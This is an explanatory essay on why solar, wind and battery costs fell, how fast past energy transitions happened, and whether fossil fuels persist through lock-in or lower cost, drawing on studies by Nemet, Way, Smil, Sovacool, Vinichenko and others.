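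Fuel sets a minimum cost for electricity from coal and gas, but not for electricity from wind and solar, which use no fuel. For example, suppose a gas plant spends $20 per megawatt-hour on fuel and $40 on everything else. Halving the other costs lowers the total from $60 to $40, and halving them again lowers it to $30. No further improvement to the plant can bring the total below $20 unless the plant also burns less fuel.

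### Who paid for the early solar panels

*How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (Nemet, 2019) describes how different countries contributed in turn, based partly on interviews with 75 people in 18 countries. A US corporate laboratory produced the first commercially usable solar cell in 1954. In the 1970s the US government paid for a large research programme and bought panels.

Japanese electronics companies then found small markets, such as pocket calculators, where solar cells did not have to compete with grid power. In 1994 Japan began subsidising rooftop panels. The subsidy shrank on a published schedule, and Nemet notes that it reached zero after ten years. Manufacturers could therefore plan for the growing market and the end of support. MacroPolo (2021), a think-tank that studied China's economy, reports that installation costs fell by more than 65% in the programme's first decade.

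Germany's feed-in tariff of 2000 quadrupled the market for solar panels. German engineering firms developed machines that automated panel production. Chinese entrepreneurs, nearly all of whom had trained in Australia, then built factories that could each make a gigawatt of panels a year. From 2013 China was also the largest buyer.

Nobody planned this sequence. German customers paid for much of the early growth, which cut prices for buyers everywhere, and most of the manufacturing ended up in China. A government that considered only its own country's gains might have spent less. Nemet also points out that solar power took six decades to become cheap, and argues that steadier public support could have shortened that time.

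### What made the panels cheaper

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) tries to separate the reasons solar panels became cheaper. In 2015 dollars, a panel cost $29.07 per watt of capacity in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012. The paper uses an equation relating this cost to the panel's efficiency, its materials and the size of the factory to calculate how much changes in each contributed to the fall.

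Several improvements made solar panels cheaper, and none dominated. Panels became almost twice as efficient, which accounted for 23% of the fall in cost. Cheaper materials other than silicon accounted for 21%, cheaper silicon for 16%, and thinner, less wasteful slices of silicon for 14%. Larger slices and larger factories contributed 11% each, and fewer faulty panels contributed 7%.

Kavlak and colleagues then traced these improvements to broader causes, attributing 59% of the fall in cost to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to learning by doing, the small gains that come from repeating routine work. Most of the rest came from cheap silicon that the computer-chip industry had made available.

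Policies that created a market for solar panels could have contributed to all three broader causes, because companies do research and build factories when they expect to sell more. If private companies produced half of the research gains, these policies account for about 60% of the fall (22 + 7 + 29.5). If private research achieved nothing, they still account for 29%.

These percentages mostly reflect the early years, because almost 90% of the fall in dollars came before 2001. The proportional falls were closer, at 86% before 2001 and 74% after. Larger factories were the biggest single cause of the fall after 2001, accounting for 36% of it, so the study's overall figures understate the importance of scale to the more recent falls. Its data also stop in 2012, before much of China's expansion.

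In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019), the Australian solar researcher Martin Green objects that the calculation leaves out the chance encounters between people and events without which solar power would probably still be expensive. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to use the percentages as instructions for cutting costs, because the equation can show how much a larger factory saved but can't explain why somebody decided to build it.

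### What solar, wind and batteries cost now

The 2025 costs in the table come from *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency. The figure for new batteries is an estimate from *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), by the energy think-tank Ember.

| Technology | Average cost in 2025 | Fall since 2010 | Added in 2025 |
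|---|---|---|---|
| Large solar farms | $44 per megawatt-hour | 89% | 511 gigawatts of solar of all kinds |
| Onshore wind | $33 per megawatt-hour | 71% | About 150 gigawatts |
| Four-hour grid batteries | $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage | About 95% | About 250 gigawatt-hours |

China built most of this capacity at low cost, which pulls the averages down. Outside China, solar power averaged $55 and onshore wind $51. Even so, more than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market. Existing coal plants are harder to undercut because their construction costs are already sunk.

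New gas plants are becoming more expensive. Data centres have helped cause a shortage of gas turbines, and Dardour and colleagues report that the cost of building an efficient gas plant in the United States has roughly doubled, to about $2,400 per kilowatt. Because gas is cheap in the United States, electricity from a new plant there still costs only about $53 per megawatt-hour, compared with close to $100 in Germany, Italy and Japan.

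Ember finds that solar farms and rooftop panels generated 2,778 terawatt-hours in 2025, 30% more than the year before, and that the increase met three quarters of the growth in the world's electricity demand. It also finds that renewables, including hydropower, overtook coal, with 33.8% of generation against 33.0%. The IEA puts coal very slightly ahead, with both at about 34%, according to Axios' *Solar power drives a renewables inflection point* (2026).

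Batteries are now the fastest-improving part of the system. Dardour and colleagues estimate that the cost of a complete grid battery fell by almost 30% in 2025. Ember puts the fall in battery costs at 45%, perhaps because it leaves out some of the cost of installation. If the batteries added in 2025 charge and discharge once a day, they can move about 90 terawatt-hours of electricity a year from midday to other times, equal to 14% of the increase in solar output in 2025.

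### Would a fast transition save money?

Most forecasts based on Wright's law give a single future cost. Way and colleagues instead estimated a range, using

change in log cost = −*b* × (change in log cumulative production) + random error

They assumed that 19% of each year's error carries over into the next. They estimated *b* and the usual size of the errors from past data, so a technology with an erratic history gets a wider range.

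Earlier work had tested the method on 50 technologies by forecasting from past dates, using only the data available at the time. Across about 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, the errors were about as large as the method predicted. For coal, oil and gas, Way and colleagues used a different model, in which prices fluctuate but tend to return to their long-run average.

They applied these forecasts to three futures: the world stops using fossil fuels by about 2050, it stops by about 2070, or fossil fuels remain dominant. The 2050 transition had about an 80% chance of costing less than continuing with fossil fuels. Its expected saving up to 2070, in present value, was about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% and about $5 trillion at 5%. Neither figure includes the benefit of avoiding climate damage.

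The fast transition needs a larger electricity grid, which would cost an extra $140 billion a year in 2050, but the savings from cheaper energy would be larger. The fast transition saves more than the slower one because the world stops paying for expensive fuel sooner.

Way and colleagues forecast only the cost of a transition. They chose how quickly countries would build clean technology, so the 80% is not the chance that a fast transition will happen. They also used the same fossil-fuel prices in all three futures, although a large fall in demand would probably lower those prices. Cheaper oil would make it harder to persuade the last users to switch, and Way and colleagues accept that governments would still need policies to discourage fossil fuels.

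Older models greatly underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, but it actually cost about $20.

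Part of the error came from limits that modellers set by hand. A model that searches for the cheapest pathway and includes future cost declines may build solar farms impossibly fast, so modellers capped solar's growth or set a minimum cost. Real costs have repeatedly fallen below those minimums. Overestimating the cost of solar also makes cutting emissions now look worse in these models than removing carbon dioxide decades later.

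### Does building more make it cheaper?

The close link between production and cost does not prove that making more panels lowers their cost. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, so some of the link comes from falling costs raising production. Costs might also fall over time because of research that would have happened whatever the level of production. When production grows at a steady percentage each year, a curve based on time fits the data about as well as one based on production.

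Way and colleagues acknowledge that costs fall because of things that tend to accompany production, such as research and effort, rather than directly because of production. They repeated their analysis assuming that costs fall over time regardless of production, and reached similar conclusions. Whether production lowers costs still matters to an individual government, because if costs fall with time alone, it could wait and buy the technology later.

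The history of solar power is evidence against waiting for costs to fall before deploying it. Japan and Germany created demand when solar electricity cost far more than grid power, so low prices cannot explain that growth in demand. Gigawatt factories also need enough buyers for their panels. Deployment almost certainly caused part of the fall in costs, but its share is uncertain, with estimates by Kavlak and colleagues ranging from under a third to about 60%.

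Future learning rates are uncertain too. Kavlak and colleagues cite about 20% for panels, while Dardour and colleagues estimate 34% for complete solar systems. After ten doublings, costs would fall to 11% of their starting level at the first rate and to less than 2% at the second. The regional estimates range from 15% in Brazil to 49% in Europe. Both regions import most of their panels, so these rates probably reflect when each built its solar farms as much as how quickly its installers learned.

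Prices can also fall for reasons that do not last. Solar panel prices dropped by about two thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese companies had built too many factories and were selling at close to cost. Prices could rise again somewhat as companies close or merge.

Costs should fall more slowly as the industry grows. The world had 2,392 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2025, and doubling that at 2025's pace of installation would take nearly five years. If each doubling cuts costs by 20%, they would then fall by less than 5% a year, compared with about 11% when capacity doubled every two years. Dardour and colleagues expect the cost of building solar farms to fall by 40–47% by 2035, and that of onshore wind by about 20%.

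Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant, and that nuclear power has become more expensive. Reactors in the United States and France became more expensive to build as their numbers grew, partly because designs and safety rules kept changing. South Korea repeated similar designs, and its costs fell for decades. Solar panels are easier to improve because they are small and made in millions of identical copies, but Way and colleagues note that this kind of modularity explains only a small part of the difference in cost trends between technologies.

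### Permits, grid connections and finance

Cheaper panels do little to reduce the other costs of a solar farm. If a farm costs $1,000 per kilowatt and the panels account for $200, halving their price cuts the total by only 10%. Dardour and colleagues put the cost of building large solar farms at $1,180 per kilowatt in the United States and $533 in China. Solar electricity costs $62 per megawatt-hour in the United States and $65 in Germany, compared with $36 in China. They attribute the difference to slow permits, delays in connecting to the grid and higher costs for everything except the panels.

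Before a new solar or wind farm can connect to the grid, the operator has to check whether nearby power lines can carry the extra electricity. If they can't, the developer may have to pay for an upgrade. Some developers then drop out, and the operator has to redo its calculations for the projects behind them in the queue. American projects that opened in 2023 had typically waited almost five years after requesting a connection, compared with less than two years for those that opened in 2008.

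A solar or wind farm with batteries usually takes one to two years to build once it has its permits and grid connection. The European Union has tried to speed up permits, but Dardour and colleagues report that bottlenecks remain. Making more panels, turbines and batteries does not shorten these delays, and a rush of new projects can lengthen them.

Borrowing costs can also cancel out savings on equipment. In 2025 the average cost of building a solar farm fell by about 6%, but the cost of its electricity did not change, mainly because finance became more expensive. A kilowatt of solar capacity costs $667 on average to build and generates about 1.4 megawatt-hours a year. Repaying that over 25 years adds about $27 to the cost of each megawatt-hour at an interest rate of 3%, and about $52 at 10%. Dardour and colleagues find rates of around 3% in countries such as Australia and above 10% in the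 riskiest economies, so the same panels can produce much more expensive power in a poor country.

### Dependence on Chinese factories

China has more than 90% of the world's capacity to make solar panels and their main parts, while the United States has about 2% and the European Union about 1%. Increasing returns helped create this concentration and now help preserve it. Chinese factories are larger and closer to their suppliers, so a new factory elsewhere starts with higher costs and has trouble winning the orders that would lower them.

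China's government can therefore affect solar prices around the world. In April 2026 it ended a tax rebate on exports of some solar products, and Dardour and colleagues expect this change to add to upward pressure on costs this year. The government is also trying to reduce the number of manufacturers. A trade dispute, or a disaster in one of the main manufacturing regions, could delay solar projects in dozens of countries.

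Dependence on imported solar panels is less urgent than dependence on imported fuel. When the Strait of Hormuz closed, importers lost oil and gas they had expected to burn within weeks. If China stopped exporting panels, new solar farms would be delayed, but existing ones would keep running for decades, giving importers time to find other suppliers. However, solar farms rely on electronic equipment that manufacturers can sometimes update remotely, which creates a more immediate security risk.

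Several governments now support domestic factories, whose products usually cost more than imports. If panels make up a fifth of the cost of a solar farm, paying 50% more for them would raise the total by 10%.

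## How fast energy systems have changed in the past

Cheap solar panels and batteries make a quick move away from fossil fuels more affordable, but researchers disagree about how fast an energy system can change. The geographer Vaclav Smil argues that transitions take generations. *The history and politics of energy transitions* (Sovacool, 2016) lists ten that took 16 years or less. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

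Willis Carrier invented the first modern air conditioning system in 1902, cheap window units went on sale in 1947, and by 1963 a quarter of Americans had air conditioning. Reaching that share took 61 years if the decades of development are included, or 16 years from when people could buy an affordable unit.

Sales also change much faster than the equipment people already own. When American rules required catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust, every new car had one within a year. But the converters took ten years to reach 80% of the cars on the road and 20 years to reach 98%, according to *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016).

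One country can change much faster than the world. Natural gas reached half of the Netherlands' energy supply 12 years after a large discovery there, but it still supplied less than 25% of the world's energy in 2015. A new fuel can also grow without an old one declining. Oil overtook coal as the world's largest energy source in the 1960s, yet the world burned more coal in 2025 than ever before.

### The logistic curve

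New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users switch. The usual formula is the logistic function:

*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *s* is the market share in year *t*, *t*₀ is the year it reaches half, and *k* sets the speed. The ratio of the new technology's share to everything else's, *s* / (1 − *s*), grows by a factor of e^*k* each year. At a share of 10% this ratio is 1/9, and at 90% it is 9, which is 81 times as much. The time from 10% to 90% is therefore

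ln(81) / *k* ≈ 4.39 / *k*

Electric cars in Norway fit the curve fairly well. They made up about 6% of new cars sold in 2013 and 89% in 2024, so the ratio of electric to other cars sold rose from 0.064 to 8.1, about 127-fold, in 11 years. That makes *k* ln(127) / 11 = 0.44, and at that rate going from 10% to 90% of sales takes ten years. But only a little over a quarter of the cars on Norwegian roads were electric by the end of 2024.

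The curve also explains why a transition can look negligible for years. At Norway's pace, a technology with 1% of the market gains about half a percentage point in the next year, while one with 50% gains about 11 points.

### Generations or a decade?

Smil's case rests mainly on shares of world energy. Coal passed 25% in 1871, more than 500 years after the first commercial mines opened in England. Oil passed 25% in 1953, 94 years after Edwin Drake drilled the first commercial well in Pennsylvania. Smil thinks large countries with expensive infrastructure cannot speed up such changes much, and he calls replacing the fossil-fuel system "the work of generations of engineers".

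The long transition times he reports depend partly on when he starts counting. By his count, oil took about 80 years to reach a quarter of American energy. But Sovacool cites another estimate that oil's share grew from 2.4% in 1900 to 24% in 1925, so most of those 80 years passed before oil had a significant market.

Sovacool counts the years a technology took to go from 1% to 25% of its market. His cases include the adoption of 185 million improved cookstoves in China between 1983 and 1998, and a programme in Indonesia that raised the number of gas stoves from 3 million to 43 million in three years. Between 1976 and 1981, Denmark went from generating 90% of its electricity with oil to generating 95% with coal.

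Sovacool's earlier article, *How long will it take?*, used the same kind of evidence. Grubler and colleagues replied that many of its fast cases happened in small markets, or in places that adopted a technology after others had spent decades developing it. Denmark already had pipes carrying heat from central boilers to homes, which made it easier to use waste heat from power stations. Sixteen energy technologies took an average of 22 years to go from first commercial use to adoption by 2.5% of potential users.

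Using 25% as the endpoint, instead of the more common 50%, also shortens the measured time, but by less than the half they claim. On a logistic curve, going from 1% to 25% takes about 76% as long as going from 1% to 50%, so Sovacool's times should increase by about a third. Sixteen years would become 21, which is still much less than a lifetime.

Their argument about complexity is stronger. They compared how long different changes to transport took in the United States and the Soviet Union, measured as the time from 10% to 90% of the final level:

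| Change | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives | 12 years | 13 years |
| Improving existing railway track | 26 years | 27 years |
| Building the railway network | 54 years | 37 years |
| Building all transport infrastructure | 80 years | 80 years |

A new locomotive could run on the old track, much as an electric car can use existing roads. China's cookstoves were also simple replacements, which helps explain why a programme that reached over half a billion people moved so fast. A country that has built more around a technology tends to take longer to leave it. England, which industrialised on coal, phased out coal-burning systems later and more slowly than southern European countries that had never relied on coal as much.

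### France, the Netherlands, Ontario and electric cars

France is probably the best example of a large country changing its electricity supply quickly. Nuclear power supplied 4% of its electricity in 1970, 10% in 1978 and almost 40% in 1982. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government planned a large series of reactors, and work began on 56 between 1974 and 1989. A powerful state-owned utility built them to standard designs. But France had founded its atomic energy agency in 1945 and started its first research reactor in 1948, so the fast phase followed almost three decades of preparation. The reactors also did little to reduce the oil used in cars.

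Natural gas rose from less than 2% of Dutch energy in 1959 to 5% in 1965 and 50% in 1971. The government helped by closing the Limburg coal mines, which eliminated some 75,000 jobs, and by subsidising new industries there. Gas was cheap and domestic, so consumers had an immediate reason to switch. It still supplied 45% of Dutch energy in 2010, which shows that a fast transition can create a new lock-in, in this case to another fossil fuel.

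Removing the last part of an old system can take years, as it did in Ontario. Coal supplied 25% of the Canadian province's electricity in 2003, 15% in 2008, 3% in 2011 and none in 2014. This was fast by historical standards, but seven years later than the government had promised. Ontario was able to bring back nuclear reactors that had been out of service, an option few places have.

Norway's electric cars had a long preparation too. The country began exempting them from purchase tax in 1990, 23 years before they reached 6% of sales. In China, plug-in cars, including hybrids, went from roughly 6% of sales in 2020 to nearly half in 2024. This change was fast even though China is the world's largest car market, but it relied on lithium-ion batteries, which had been on sale since 1991. At the end of 2024, fewer than one in ten vehicles on Chinese roads could plug in. Even so, the Energy Institute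 reports that China's petrol and diesel use has fallen for two years, though some of the fall in diesel use came from gas-powered lorries and a slump in construction.

### How quickly fossil power has declined

A climate target requires fossil fuels to shrink, and most studies of transitions measure only the growth of their replacements. Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, instead looked for ten-year periods between 1960 and 2018 in which a fossil fuel lost ground in electricity. They measured the decline as

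(output at the start − output at the end) / average total electricity supply

Suppose a country generates 100 of its 300 terawatt-hours of electricity from coal, and ten years later generates 60 of 340. The decline is the drop of 40 terawatt-hours divided by the average total of 320, or 12.5%. If coal stayed at 100 while the total grew from 300 to 400, its share would fall from 33% to 25%, but the decline by this measure would be zero.

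Among 105 countries and several world regions, the fastest declines were mostly in small systems:

| Annual electricity supply | Fastest declines over ten years |
|---|---|
| Under 50 terawatt-hours | More than 30%, in ten cases |
| 100 to 1,000 terawatt-hours | 30%, coal in the UK, 2007–2017 |
| Single countries above 1,000 terawatt-hours | 19%, coal in the United States, 2008–2018 |
| All OECD countries | 11%, coal, 2008–2018 |
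| World | 5%, oil, 1977–1987 |

A large system contains many kinds of power plants and political interests, and the same pressure rarely affects all of them at once. Most fast declines in larger systems happened under at least one of three conditions. Some countries switched to another fossil fuel, often using much of the same equipment. Others built nuclear plants because they worried about the security of their fuel imports. In the former Soviet Union, demand for electricity collapsed along with the economy. Wind and solar power contributed most to several later declines, including Britain's coal exit, but only where demand was flat or falling.

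Vinichenko and colleagues then compared this record with pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C. In pathways that exceed the limit only slightly or not at all, coal power in Asia had to decline by a median of 31% between 2020 and 2030. In 23 of the 35 pathways, the decline had no precedent in any system above 100 terawatt-hours. Conditions were also less favourable in Asia than in the OECD. The OECD's coal plants averaged 31 years old when the decline began, and demand grew by 1% in a decade. Asia's plants averaged 12 years old in 2020, and the pathways included demand growth of 27%.

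Vinichenko and colleagues acknowledge that a decline without precedent is still possible. Their data stop in 2018, when solar power and batteries cost much more than they do now. Coal generation fell in China and India in 2025, according to the Energy Institute, but by then half the decade in which the pathways called for a steep decline had passed. In the United States, coal generation rose by 13% that year because gas had become more expensive.

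### Have new sources replaced old ones?

The sociologists Richard York and Shannon Bell argued in *Energy Transitions or Additions?* (2019) that the world has never had the kind of energy transition climate policy needs, because new sources have added to the old ones rather than replacing them. In an earlier study of most countries over about 50 years, York found that each extra unit of non-fossil electricity displaced less than a tenth of a unit of fossil electricity. One reason may be that people use more energy when it is cheaper or more plentiful.

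A new energy source can even increase demand for an old one. The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues that energy sources depend on one another. British coal mines, for example, needed huge amounts of timber to hold up their tunnels. According to Daily Planet, a blog that summarises his argument, Fressoz also thinks the familiar story of one fuel replacing another has served to delay climate action.

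Critics reply that some countries have replaced old fuels, even though world totals don't show it. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Has There Really Never Been An Energy Transition?*, Ted Nordhaus calls the claim "narrowly true but broadly misleading", because rich countries have almost entirely stopped burning wood and other traditional biomass for energy. He still expects fossil fuels to be hard to displace. National replacements are enough for the climate only if they add up to a global fall in fossil-fuel use, which has not happened so far.

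The world used about 9.8 exajoules more energy in 2025 than in 2024, according to figures in DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Fossil fuels supplied 6.0 exajoules of the increase, or 61%. Their share of total energy fell slightly because it had been higher than that, at 86%. A fuel's share can fall this way for decades while people burn more of it every year.

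| Fuel | Change in use, 2025 | Projected change in emissions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | +0.7% | +0.6% |
| Oil | +1.3% | −1.9% |
| Gas | +1.6% | −0.3% |

The 2026 projections come from the Global Carbon Project, which attributes the fall in oil emissions mainly to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Total fossil emissions are likely to fall by 0.4%, but Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. Coal shows the risk of calling a peak too early. Its use seemed to have peaked in 2014, but Evans and Nam report that it was 2.8% higher in 2025.

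Electricity is the sector closest to replacing fossil fuels. Clean sources met all the growth in demand in 2025, and fossil generation was flat on the Energy Institute's figures, with slightly less coal and slightly more gas. *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* (Lempriere, 2026) reports a similar turning point using data from Ember. Ember's *From OECD to emerging markets* reports that fossil generation is now falling in major emerging economies for the first time this century, apart from the pandemic year of 2020.

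Whether China appears to be moving away from coal depends on the measure. *China's coal-fired power share falls below 50% for first time* (Chu, 2026) reports that coal supplied 49.7% of the country's electricity in the first half of 2026. Yet the Global Carbon Project expects China's emissions from coal, including coal burned in industry, to rise by 0.3% this year.

Solar power, wind power and electric cars now offset about two thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise add worldwide. If demand keeps growing at the same rate, the yearly contribution from these technologies must grow by about half before emissions stop rising. York and Bell's description therefore still fits global energy use as a whole, but it fits electricity much less well than when they wrote it.

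### Is history a fair guide to a planned transition?

Most past transitions happened because people found a better or cheaper source of energy, and nobody was trying to eliminate the old one. Sovacool argues that governments can now learn from those transitions and move faster. Several of his ten examples were deliberate, including the French reactors, the Chinese cookstoves and Ontario's phase-out of coal.

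Grubler and colleagues were less hopeful, because much of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to society rather than to the person who buys the equipment. By contrast, electric light took over 80% of American lighting within 25 years because it was better than gas and kerosene and kept getting cheaper. Grubler and colleagues compared Indonesia's free gas stoves with the price of a Tesla in California and the state's lack of charging points. That comparison is now outdated, because falling battery costs have made electric cars attractive to ordinary buyers.

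History is therefore a poor guide to how long clean technologies will take to get started, because solar power, wind power and electric cars are already past their slow early decades. It is more useful for judging how long old equipment takes to wear out and how much harder large systems are to change. There have also been few attempts to cut fossil fuel use while demand was growing quickly, which is what much of Asia would have to do.

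Wind and solar power together supplied 17.1% of the world's electricity in 2025. Their output grew by 18% that year and total generation by 3%, which implies a *k* of about 0.16. If they followed that logistic curve, they would supply half of the world's electricity by about 2035 and 90% by the late 2040s. Their growth may well slow before then, because a grid that depends on them needs more storage and power lines, and some countries will prefer nuclear or hydropower. Electricity is also only about 22% of the energy that people and businesses use directly, so most cars, boilers and furnaces would still have to switch to it.

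## Lock-in or lower cost: why fossil fuels persist

Fossil fuels may have persisted simply because, for most of the past century, no other energy source offered as much for the price. If so, ordinary competition explains their persistence without a theory of lock-in.

Fossil fuels have real advantages. A kilogram of petrol contains about 12 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a kilogram of car battery holds about 0.2. Even if the engine wastes three quarters of the petrol's energy, each kilogram provides more than 15 times as much energy for driving as a kilogram of battery. Fuel can also be stored until it is needed. A power company can leave coal in a heap until a cold January evening, and the European Union can store roughly 1,100 terawatt-hours of gas underground. The grid batteries added worldwide in 2025 can hold less than a four-thousandth of that.

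Supply is not running out either. In 1980 the world's proven oil reserves would have lasted about 30 years at that year's rate of production. By 2015 companies had pumped more oil than those reserves contained, yet proven reserves would have lasted about 50 years. In *Will We Ever Stop Using Fossil Fuels?*, Covert, Greenstone and Knittel (2016) describe a world counting on cheap fossil fuels to run out or clean technology to undercut them. They thought that relying on either without policy meant relying heavily on hope. In a talk reported by the Oil & Gas Journal, Covert named one possible exception, coal in North America.

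The supply half of their argument has held up better than the other half. In a passage quoted in MasterResource's *‘Peak Oil’ Over, Economists Study Climate Policy Costs* (2016), they calculated that with batteries at $325 per kilowatt-hour, oil would have to pass $350 a barrel before an electric car was cheaper to run. Battery packs now cost about a third as much. If the break-even oil price fell in proportion, it would be about $115 a barrel, and oil passed $100 this September.

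Covert and colleagues argue that fossil fuels persist because they are cheap and their users do not pay for the damage they cause. Neither reason is lock-in, which depends on past choices. A factory that can dump waste in a river for free will keep doing so whatever its history.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three claims that people often run together:

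- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects, but they do no harm.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time.
- **Third degree:** the choice is worse, people had the information to see it, and they had a feasible way to do better.

Only the third conflicts with the standard economic view that people acting in their own interest will find the best available outcome.

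Much carbon lock-in looks first-degree on this scheme. Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of a firm whose old equipment is still cheaper to run than to replace, which is true of many old coal plants. Other cases look second-degree. A company that built a coal plant in 2010 could reasonably have expected solar power to stay expensive, because forecasters greatly underestimated how fast solar costs would fall.

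Liebowitz and Margolis define third-degree path dependence by the benefit to society as a whole, so climate damage has to be counted. Governments have had good evidence of that damage since at least 1995, which leaves the question of whether they had a feasible remedy. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if arranging a switch costs too much, no feasible alternative existed. If political opposition counts as one of those costs, almost any bad outcome becomes unavoidable by definition, so it seems better not to count it. Australia had a working carbon price for two years and emissions fell, so the remedy was feasible until parliament repealed it.

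A strong case for lock-in also requires evidence that past reliance on fossil fuels kept people from the better option. Lobbies that grew up with the fossil industry could be the causal link, but the lack of a carbon price is not enough on its own to establish one.

### The keyboard and the videotape

Unruh cites the QWERTY keyboard, VHS videotape and the light-water nuclear reactor as apparently inferior designs that became dominant. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute that the first two were inferior.

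Their 1990 article *The Fable of the Keys* re-examined the US Navy experiments that David had cited in favour of the Dvorak keyboard. August Dvorak, who had designed and patented the keyboard, was serving as a naval officer and was the Navy's leading expert on such studies. The typists who retrained on his layout were not comparable with those who took extra training on QWERTY. In a 1956 government study, ten typists trained on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day and took more than 25 days to regain their old speed. When they and a group of QWERTY typists then trained further, the QWERTY group improved faster.

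Ten typists is a small sample, and Dvorak's supporters accuse the man who ran the 1956 study of bias. Later estimates put the advantage of Dvorak's layout at a few per cent, which might not justify the retraining. The problem with the videotape story is that Sony's Betamax went on sale before VHS, so an early lead should have helped Betamax. It lost largely because its first tapes, unlike the first VHS tapes, were too short to record a whole film.

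These corrections remove the most famous evidence that markets often settle on a bad technology. They matter less for fossil fuels, because the evidence of climate damage does not depend on which technology should have prevailed in 1900.

### The savings that engineers found

Unruh began from the dispute between engineers and economists over whether hidden costs explain the energy-efficiency gap, the difference between the savings that look profitable on paper and those people make. He sided mostly with the engineers. He cited Dow Chemical, which had found dozens of money-saving energy projects a year for over a decade, and the typical car engine, which delivered only 25% of its fuel's energy to the drive train. But preventing such waste may cost more than the fuel it would save. Unruh conceded that systematic study had not resolved the dispute.

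*Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) reports a field test with about 30,000 low-income households in Michigan. A federal programme offered them free insulation, draught-proofing and, in some cases, a new furnace. The researchers chose about a quarter of the households at random and sent people to visit them, phone them and help with the forms. About 6% of these households had the work done, compared with less than 1% of the others.

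Comparing weatherised homes with the rest would have been misleading, because people who apply may differ from people who don't. The researchers compared the two whole groups instead. Suppose average bills fell by $10 a year more in the encouraged group, where an extra 5% of homes had the work done. Each of those extra homes then saved

$10 / 0.05 = $200 a year

Weatherised homes used 10–20% less energy, according to JLC's *Is Weatherization Worth It?*. The article puts lifetime savings at about $2,400 per household, based on the 2015 version of a study by Fowlie and colleagues. The work cost about twice that. Fowlie and colleagues reported in 2015 that engineering models had predicted 2.5 times the actual savings, and the published version raised this to more than three times. Weatherised homes were not significantly warmer, so extra heating does not explain the shortfall. The published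 study puts the average return at about −7.8% a year, even after counting the benefit of lower emissions.

Weatherisation experts complained to Green Building Advisor that headlines had made too much of the result. The programme exists to help poor families, and some of its money goes on repairs and safety. The Energy Department's national evaluation for 2008 found energy savings worth 1.4 times the cost of the efficiency measures, though it did not assign homes at random. Peter Christensen and colleagues later studied a similar programme in Illinois and attributed up to 41% of the shortfall in savings to biased engineering models and 43% to uneven workmanship. Better workmanship could therefore recover part of the missing savings.

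Most households also turned down the free work, even after repeated visits, so the hassle or their distrust of the offer evidently put them off. The economists' suspicion looks right for these homes, but it may be less right elsewhere. Hunt Allcott and Nathan Wozny (2014) found that American car buyers would pay only about 76 cents to avoid a dollar of future petrol costs, a modest gap that hidden costs do not obviously explain.

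### Four meanings of "cheaper"

People who disagree about whether fossil fuels are cheaper are often comparing different costs. Greenstone (2025), in *The Economics of the Global Energy Challenge*, argues that choosing an energy source means choosing energy prices, air pollution and a climate together. The private cost of a power plant reflects only energy prices, and reflects them incompletely, because a solar plant's cost leaves out the cost of supplying customers when the sun is down.

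Batteries have made it much cheaper to supply solar power at night. At the 2025 average price of $140 per kilowatt-hour, a battery that lasts 15 years costs about $15 a year for each kilowatt-hour it holds, with interest at 7%. If it charges and discharges every day, storage adds about $42 to each megawatt-hour. If a solar farm stores half its output, the average cost of its electricity rises by $21 per megawatt-hour. For a battery used only ten times a year, during dark and windless weeks, storage costs about $1,500 per megawatt-hour, so a gas plant with a full store of fuel is still likely to be cheaper for those weeks.

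These system costs grow with the share of wind and solar power. In *Integration Costs Revisited* (2015), Lion Hirth, Falko Ueckerdt and Ottmar Edenhofer put them at €25–35 per megawatt-hour once wind supplies 30–40% of a region's electricity. This estimate predates the fall in battery prices, and the costs would be lower in a country with plenty of hydropower.

In a country that already has a lot of solar power, electricity might cost $40 per megawatt-hour from a new solar farm and $55 from a new gas plant. Making the solar power reliable adds $25 for batteries, power lines and a little backup gas. Climate damage, at the $85 a tonne that Black and colleagues use, adds about $30 for the gas plant and $5 for the solar farm's backup gas. Because solar farms all sell at midday, they earn an average of $35 per megawatt-hour, while the gas plant sells mostly in the evening and earns $70.

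| Measure, per megawatt-hour | Solar | Gas | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cost | $40 | $55 | Solar |
| Cost of a reliable supply | $65 | $55 | Gas |
| Reliable supply plus climate damage | $70 | $85 | Solar |
| Investor's profit | −$5 | $15 | Gas |

A campaigner citing the first row and a gas executive citing the second can both be right. The third row is the best guide to what society should build, but investors respond to the fourth, which a government could change with a carbon price or a guaranteed price for solar power.

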